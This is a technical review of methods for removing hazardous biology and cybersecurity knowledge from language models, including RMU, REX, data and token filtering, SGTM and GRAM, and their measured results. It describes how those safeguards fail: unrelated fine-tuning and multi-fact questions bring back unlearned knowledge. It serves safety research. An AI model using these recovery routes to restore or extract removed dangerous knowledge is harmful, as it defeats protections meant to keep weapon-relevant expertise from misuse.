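Li and colleagues reported in the same paper that further training on the cybersecurity forget set undoes RMU's effect. This doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the model, because the forget set could have taught it again. Results from training on other data are more informative.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied nine unlearning methods to three current open models, then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed. RMU had lowered Qwen3.5's biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, and the training raised it to 78.3%. In Intern-S2, the training raised the score from 37.4% after RMU to 82.0%. In Gemma 4, a method that raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set had lowered the score to 28.6%, and the training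 raised it to 77.4%.

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) found something similar with news articles. General instruction training almost certainly didn't include the articles, yet it raised a model's score on questions about the ones it had unlearned from 40.2 to 58.1. Its score on articles it was supposed to remember rose only from 51.6 to 53.8, so the model hadn't simply become better at answering questions.

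*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined why unlearned knowledge can return after unrelated training, using networks trained on logical clauses. Unlearning often leaves the weights close to their old values, so almost any small disturbance might undo it. Alternatively, new training might specifically reverse the change that unlearning made. The measurements supported the second explanation, since unrelated training moved the weights almost entirely in the opposite direction from unlearning.

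The invented company network shows how this can happen. Part C still carried the answer "Lindqvist", but part D overrode it. Any training that shrinks D brings "Lindqvist" back, even if the training text never mentions him. If a developer had erased what C contains, training on other companies couldn't restore his name.

### Does recovery mean the knowledge was only hidden?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

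$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance variation in training.

Researchers tested indirectly whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, then trained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so correct answers about the last fifth have to come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training. This was true of all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, at settings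 that only slightly reduced general performance. As a control, the researchers took a model that had never seen a list of invented birthdays and trained it on four fifths of them in the same way. It scored at most 31% on the rest.

If the facts were not independent, quick recovery would be much weaker evidence that the model had kept them. A model that has lost specialist virology but kept general biology might relearn virology quickly, just as rats that already knew an arena learned new flavors and places in one trial. Deeb and Roger also note that relearning speed means little without a baseline, and O'Brien and colleagues have since supplied a rough one. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. These models resisted 10,000 steps of training on such text, whereas earlier safeguards on finished models had typically failed within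 several hundred. Models that never learned the material therefore seem to need far more training to acquire it than models that have supposedly unlearned it.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) raises a different objection, that further training produces a new model and so doesn't test the unlearned one. This matters for predicting what an unmodified model will reveal, but less for deciding whether the information was in the weights, because training on independent facts can't supply the missing ones. Tests that don't change the weights also suggest that unlearned facts remain in them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions combining several facts often recovered unlearned facts more readily than direct questions did. That would make sense if unlearning blocks one route to a fact and leaves others open, like the second routes that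 Hochman and colleagues found.

The inference also has limits, which Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Even if a model fails to recover the facts, its developers can't conclude that the knowledge is gone, since the unlearning method might hide each fact separately. Facts that a model learned in a short extra round of training also behaved differently from pretrained ones. Recovery of the invented birthdays was under 35% with two of the three methods, so benchmarks built on invented facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is. The test doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with all the others. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP before using it, partly because some of its questions test skills.

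Recovery of independent facts is therefore strong evidence that the information was still in the model. Recovery of a whole WMDP score is weaker evidence, because the questions overlap and new training may teach something relevant. But instruction data without its life-science parts probably couldn't have taught Qwen3.5 enough biology to raise its score from 44% to 78%.

### Moving the knowledge before deleting it

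Jin and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, designed REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which aims to actually delete the knowledge. Gradient routing normally begins in pretraining, but REX applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. In these models, a component called the router scores the experts in each layer and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. All three models in the study use eight experts per token, chosen from 128 or 256.

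REX begins by adding eight experts to every layer. To choose their starting weights, it counts how often the router selects each existing expert $i$ on hazardous and on general text, and ranks the experts by the difference

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference between how often they are selected for hazardous tokens and how often for general ones. An expert selected for 12% of hazardous tokens and 1% of general ones, a difference of 11 percentage points, is a better candidate than a generalist selected for 30% and 28%, a difference of 2. REX also scales down the originals to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their former strength so that they compete less with the copies.

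Training then continues on both kinds of text with masked gradients. Hazardous text can update only the added experts, general text can update only the original experts, and both can update the router. Attention and the other shared parts stay frozen. The added experts are also unavailable on general text, so the original experts are trained to work without them. This addresses the co-adaptation that undermined the simpler form of gradient routing in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments.

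Two further losses train the router. The first depends on $\bar z$, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the added experts. In Qwen3.5 it is $6\max(0,\ 0.75 - \bar z)$ for hazardous text and $\max(0,\ \bar z - 0.02)$ for general text, so the penalty disappears once the added experts get at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. But an expert can have a small share and still be among the eight selected. The other loss therefore compares the highest score of any added expert, $h_{\max}$, with the eighth-highest score among the original ones, $s_8$:

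$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_8 - h_{\max})\big)$$

On general text this keeps every added expert below the cutoff by a margin of at least $\delta$.

The developer then deletes the added experts and applies a light version of RMU to remove any remaining dangerous knowledge. If the model still needs instruction training, the developer puts the added experts back, trains the whole model and deletes them again before release. The developer can give the full model to approved users, such as vaccine researchers.

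"Relocation" is a loose term for four of the six experiments, including the one on biology in Qwen3.5, because the added experts didn't change at all during the relocation stage. They remained slightly noisy copies of existing experts, and training altered only the router and the original experts.

### What REX removes

The table gives WMDP scores for each stage. The last column gives the lowest score among usable rival methods after the same instruction training.

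| | Original | Experts deleted | Deleted and cleaned up | Cleaned up, then trained | Trained with experts, then deleted | Lowest rival after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% | 76.0% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% | 75.6% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% | 60.8% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 40.6% |
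| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 29.8% | 40.1% |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 35.5% |

REX has the lowest final score in all six cases, though only by a small margin for cybersecurity in Gemma 4. For biology in Qwen3.5, the paper's main comparison is between REX, at 42.8%, and RMU, at 78.3%. RMU was the rival with the lowest score before the training. Another method, NPO, finished slightly lower than RMU, at 76.0%, but it had barely reduced the score before the training.

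The paper also reports that deleting the added experts from the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 lowers its biology score by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the experts store the knowledge. But before the cleanup, deleting the same experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%, so the rest of the network could still answer many of the questions. The cleanup damages activations in a few early layers, and the experts may simply let hazardous text bypass that damage. If so, much of the knowledge they seem to hold is in later layers that the cleanup didn't change.

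The results of training after deletion support this reading. The biology score rose to 63.0% in Qwen3.5, almost exactly its level before the cleanup, and Intern-S2 showed the same pattern (64.6%, compared with 64.3%). The training apparently undid the cleanup but not the effect of the deletion. About 20 points of the original score therefore seem to be durably gone, more than RMU alone achieved. Part of the cleanup also survived in Gemma 4 and in cybersecurity.

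When the added experts are attached during training, most hazardous text goes through them, so training is less likely to repair the damage elsewhere in the model. This would explain the lower figure of 42.8%, which applies to a developer's own training before release. Someone who downloads the finished model and trains it further does not have the added experts, so 63.0% may be a better estimate for that case.

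The choice of experts to delete also matters. In Intern-S2, deleting the added experts left the biology score at 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random original experts left it at 78.9%. The two deletions had almost the same effect on MMLU. With gradient masking alone, the biology score after deletion was 68.4%, so the other parts of the method lowered it by about four more points.

### Do biology and cybersecurity differ as predicted?

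The biology results fit the prediction well. Deletion and cleanup lowered MMLU by 4.0 to 5.6 points compared with the original models. (The paper's figure of less than 3 points for Qwen3.5 compares the model with and without the added experts, so it leaves out losses from the earlier steps.) Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57 to 75% of the loss. In Intern-S2, accuracy fell to 68.2% on these subjects but stayed at 83.2% on the others.

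Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU by only 0.9 to 2.4 points, a smaller loss of general ability than expected. Cybersecurity knowledge also wasn't clearly harder to delete than biology knowledge. Deleting the experts removed 44% of the original above-chance cybersecurity score in Qwen3.5 and 41% in Intern-S2, compared with 35% and 33% for biology. In Gemma 4, it removed little in either domain.

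However, this is a weak test of the prediction. The cybersecurity forget set is much smaller, so relocation used about 7 million tokens of hazardous text, compared with around 160 million for biology, and a smaller intervention would do less damage in any domain. More importantly, the general tests cover exam questions, common sense, word problems and following instructions, but not programming, where the loss should appear. Removing cybersecurity knowledge may also damage other skills. It lowered Gemma 4's accuracy on word problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although instruction training restored most of the lost accuracy and the other two models lost only about 3 points.

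The low cybersecurity scores are a little suspicious. After the cleanup, Intern-S2 scored 26.3%, close to chance, although 44% of the questions ask it to interpret code or network data. If it had answered even half of those correctly and guessed on the other questions, it would have scored 36%. Perhaps it lost the ability to read code, which a programming test would reveal. Or perhaps the cleanup disrupts its handling of any text that resembles the forget set, and it can still find flaws in other programs.

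## Separating dangerous knowledge during pretraining

Unlearning tends to leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, where later training can bring it back. An alternative is to leave the dangerous text out of pretraining, so that the model has no such knowledge to recover. But someone then has to find that text among hundreds of millions of documents, and the model can't provide the knowledge to anyone, including vaccine researchers. Some newer methods keep the dangerous text in the training data but confine most of what the model learns from it to weights that the developer can delete.

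### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on threat-related biology. The second uses a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and return them to the training data. The researchers also tried the first stage alone, discarding every flagged document.

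The first stage misses very little, but it flags a lot of harmless text. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share was probably lower in the real training data, where the first stage flagged 8.4% of the documents, while the classifier gave only 0.94% of them a score above 0.5.

Discarding the harmless text did little measurable harm to the model's general abilities. Average accuracy on four general tests was 56.1% without filtering and 55.5% with the first stage alone. It rose to 57.9% when the classifier also checked the text for the last phase of training. Since that is higher than the score without filtering, differences of this size may be mostly noise. Running the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

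On WMDP biology questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, the first stage lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. When the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the same stage lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. The filtered models apparently don't know the answers but can still work some out by comparing the options.

The filtered models resisted later training through 305 million tokens of papers on threat-related biology. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore their biology knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets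 and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. For example, models trained without toxic text aren't consistently harder to make toxic. The distinction resembles the one between facts and skills, since many kinds of text can teach the same skill.

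### The context window stays open

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, aiming for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

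We should expect this under the context reading of complementary learning systems theory. Filtering keeps the facts out of the slow learner, but they can still enter through the context window. The slow learner also supplies the skill of finding an answer in a passage, and removing some biology papers hardly affects that skill because it can be learned from almost any text. Similarly, the curvature edit damaged recall from the weights much more than reading from the context. A fact in the context window may even be more useful than one in the weights, because the model can answer reversed questions about it.

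Still, this test requires little more than reading, because each abstract contains the answer. Turning dozens of papers into a working plan would take specialist knowledge that the filter removed. A person who can already find the right papers also gains less from a model that can read them.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at answering from the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But none of the defenses, alone or combined, held up when the model was both trained on threat-related papers and given the abstracts. For a company that keeps its weights private, a filtered model's ability to use information supplied in its context can be an advantage. The company could release the filtered model and give approved users a database of the missing papers.

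### Filtering words instead of documents

A 1,000-word article about a war might contain 30 words on treating wounds. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those 30 words or remove the other 970 with them. Small fragments matter, since OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from French phrases in English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to software. They handled the marked tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. With removal, the model isn't trained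 to predict the token either, and a neutral marker replaces it in the input.

At any given level of medical ability, models trained with token filtering were better at biology than models trained with document filtering. With token removal, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in other sciences and in the humanities barely changed. Performance in biology fell slightly, as expected from its overlap with medicine.

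Token removal also made the knowledge slow to relearn. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one treated with RMU did.

After the same refusal training, models pretrained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. One might expect a model without medical knowledge to be harder to train this way, because it would be bad at recognizing medical questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model can refuse them just by detecting that the words are unfamiliar. That would also explain why the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

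All of this depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks slightly medical. A large enough model can learn most other subjects from what remains, but it loses some general ability.

### Gradient routing and absorption

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps text labeled as dangerous in the training data but lets it update only designated weights, which the developer later deletes. If a developer uses it from the start of pretraining, the shared weights never have to learn the dangerous knowledge from labeled text. REX, from Jin and colleagues, applies the idea to finished models by moving knowledge into removable experts.

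The main advantage is absorption, meaning that knowledge from unlabeled dangerous text also tends to end up in the designated weights. Suppose the correct score for a word is 1, and after training on labeled documents the designated weights already contribute 0.9. An unlabeled document on the same subject then produces an error of only 0.1. If the designated and shared weights each correct half of that error, the shared weights' contribution rises by just 0.05. In a model trained on filtered data, where the filter removed the labeled documents but missed this one, the shared weights would have to correct the whole error of 1. The designated neurons probably also respond more strongly to such text, so they should make more than half of the correction.

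In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge leaks outside the weights designated to hold it. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, but deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabeled. In one case, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After they deleted the designated weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Filtering out only the labeled stories would have left the full effect of all 144 million tokens. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

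Shilov and colleagues then checked which weights change when the model trains on unlabeled text. With all the masks off, Spanish text produced larger relative changes in the designated weights than in the shared ones, as absorption predicts. But the shared weights changed almost as much in response to Spanish as to English, so the size of the changes can't fully explain the low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters too.

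Spanish is also unusually easy to separate because it shares few words with English, whereas virology shares most of its words and much of its subject matter with the rest of biology. Absorption shows that a separate store can sustain itself once training has begun to fill it. But labels and masks started the process here, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training creates such a store.

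### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues call their version of gradient routing selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It sorts the training text into three classes.

| Text | Weights the model uses to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as dangerous | All | Designated weights only |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | All | All |
| Labeled as safe | Shared weights only | Shared weights only |

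The safe text trains the shared weights to work on their own, which limits the co-adaptation that undermined simpler gradient routing in the experiments with memorized stories. The unlabeled text makes absorption possible.

To test SGTM with realistic labels, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's software assigns each article a topic, so an article filed under medicine may still contain a lot of biology. The designated weights were those of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. The researchers treated a random 10% of the other articles as safe and left the rest unlabeled.

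The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. One removed only the biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute ordinary training would have needed to reach the same loss. A high figure means the model does worse on that subject, which is the goal only for biology.

| Subject | SGTM | Filter out biology | Filter out biology and related subjects |
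|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6% (the paper gives both figures). The filters have negative values because the compute saved on biology went to training on other articles.

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the broader filter did. It removed slightly more biology than the narrow filter, but did much more harm to the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still has the better trade-off, because at any point in training where the models were equally good at these subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology. But a developer who cares a lot about medicine might reasonably choose the narrow filter.

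Next the researchers trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it knew biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU and 92 million after SGTM. The narrowly filtered model needed 85 million and the broadly filtered one 92 million, so removal by SGTM lasted about as long as if the model had never seen the labeled text. Among models with equal general knowledge, however, the SGTM model recovered faster at first than the narrowly filtered one, so it had probably kept some biology knowledge that was easy to recover.

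SGTM's model also wasn't good at biology before the deletion. Ordinary training would have needed 85% less compute to match it, perhaps because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. This matters only to a developer who wants a capable version for vaccine researchers as well as a safe model. With more designated neurons and fewer masks, ordinary training would have needed 30% less compute to match the model before deletion, but still 88% less to match it afterwards.

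### Several removable modules in one model

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, are a way to give different users different knowledge without training a separate model for each. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the method at the company AE Studio, working with the AI company Anthropic. It adds a small module to every MLP layer for each dangerous subject. If $E_1$ is the ordinary MLP layer and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the output is

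$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $m_1$ is always 1, and each other $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules that can be switched on or off give 16 combinations. The NULLs models described earlier switch between thousands of neurons to isolate single sources, whereas GRAM isolates a few broad subjects.

When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns, but the general weights learn only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$. When it trains on general text, the general weights always learn, and a randomly chosen module also takes part with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$. The model therefore learns to work with or without the modules.

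Both $p_{\text{as}}$ and $p_{\text{cr}}$ involve trade-offs. In tests on children's stories, raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 made the model better at the topics it was supposed to keep, but also at the ones it was supposed to lose. Setting $p_{\text{cr}}$ to 0 made general ability worse whenever a module was on. Setting it to 1 made the general weights depend on the modules (co-adaptation) and perform badly without them. The main test on dangerous subjects used $p_{\text{as}} = 0.5$ and $p_{\text{cr}} = 0.2$.

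### What a compute ratio of 0.5 means

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios, which compare a model with an ordinary one trained on everything. Let $L(s)$ be the ordinary model's loss on a subject after $s$ training steps. The inverse function $L^{-1}$ then turns a loss back into a number of steps, and the ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

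where each $\ell$ is a loss at the end of training. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.33 on virology papers. With its virology module deleted, a GRAM model has a loss of 2.50, which the ordinary model reached at step 50,000. The ratio is 0.5.

A ratio of 0.5 can leave more than half of the GRAM model's virology knowledge in place, because loss falls slowly late in training and the second half of the steps may add fairly little. In this example, the typical probability of the correct token is 9.7% for the ordinary model and 8.2% for the GRAM model.

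The children's stories illustrate the ratios. A model with 26 million weights was trained on stories about 48 topics, four of which had removable modules. In the table below, LoRA refers to training a model without those four topics, then freezing it and training a small set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions on the forget set.

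| Compute ratio | GRAM | Filtering | LoRA | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Topics to keep | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Topics to remove | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Topics to remove, after brief retraining | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, which needed five separate training runs to produce the same five versions. Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78 on the removed topics, because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English.

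The 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering would correspond to a ratio of about 0.00014, but this doesn't mean token filtering is thousands of times better, because the two studies measured their effects differently. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test text and compared models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues counted every token and compared each model with earlier stages of a single training run.

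### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized code.

GRAM and LoRA closely matched filtering on both the subjects they kept and those they removed. They also resisted retraining much better than MaxEnt, which lost most of its effect. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens per subject, about 1/600 of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used, so it tests resistance to an attacker with very little data.

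GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. LoRA got worse in every subject when the researchers combined its four sets of extra weights. GRAM therefore has an advantage for a developer who wants to offer many combinations, but one who needs only a few could use LoRA, which doesn't require changes to the main training run.

The researchers also examined a few sentences token by token. Deleting a module mostly raised the loss on specialist terms, such as "scission" in nuclear physics, and left the loss on ordinary words almost unchanged. The examples were hand-picked, but they suggest that the modules mainly hold a subject's vocabulary and facts.

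### Larger models still know more

Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data in proportion. With the other modules deleted, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, and retraining recovered less. LoRA and filtering followed the same pattern. This is likely because a small model mostly learns general language from any text, and no method removes that general language, while a large model also learns the specialist material. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

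Larger models still know more about the removed subjects than smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues note, even though the ratio falls. Each ratio compares a model with an ordinary one of its own size, and ordinary models also improve as they grow. Suppose the ratio on virology were 0.6 at 50 million weights and 0.3 at 5 billion. The larger model would know as much virology as an ordinary model of its size that was 30% of the way through training, which is far more than any finished model with 50 million weights would know. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a developer can't infer safety from the ratio.

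All of these results measure how well models predict text. Nobody has yet shown how well GRAM's separation survives the instruction-following training that every chatbot needs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary. When the research appeared in July 2026, the company had not used GRAM in any production model and wasn't sure it ever would.

### Choosing between filtering and routing

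When the labels are accurate and only one version of the model will be released, filtering is hard to improve on. It is simple, takes little compute, and leaves no dangerous knowledge in the model to switch back on. In these experiments, routing mostly just matched its performance.

Routing removes knowledge better than filtering or LoRA when some of the training data is unlabeled. Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 400 million weights by hiding the labels on half the training data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabeled text as general text. For GRAM, they let all the modules learn from it. The ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's general ability was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

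The comparison somewhat favors routing. A cautious developer wouldn't treat all unlabeled text as safe, and could discard anything doubtful, as the first stage of the biology filter does. The missing labels were also random, so the labeled half was representative. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. They might catch journal articles but miss the same information in a forum post or another language, where the designated weights may not respond to it either. Absorption should work less well on such text, but none of these experiments tested that.

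Overlapping subjects are difficult for both approaches. An article about how a virus causes disease is useful to doctors and possibly to an attacker, and a filter has to either keep or discard it. Routing can divide what the model learns from the article between two sets of weights, which may be why SGTM kept more medical knowledge than the broad filter. Deleting the designated weights still harmed the model's knowledge of medicine. GRAM's $p_{\text{as}}$ lets a developer choose how much such harm to accept, but it doesn't remove the overlap. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

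Neither approach can do much about an ability that a model can rebuild from what it keeps. This is a minor problem for arbitrary facts, since a model can at best guess a laboratory result that appears only in the removed papers. It is much more serious for skills. The study of influential documents found that models learn a method from many different examples of it, and most examples of careful reasoning about code are ordinary programming. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text about a subject, which isn't necessarily the text that teaches the ability.

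GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks, operating systems and cryptography, while the general weights learned from 2.4 billion tokens of code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but the general weights could still contain most of what a model needs to read an unfamiliar program and find a flaw in it. The researchers didn't test whether the model could do so.
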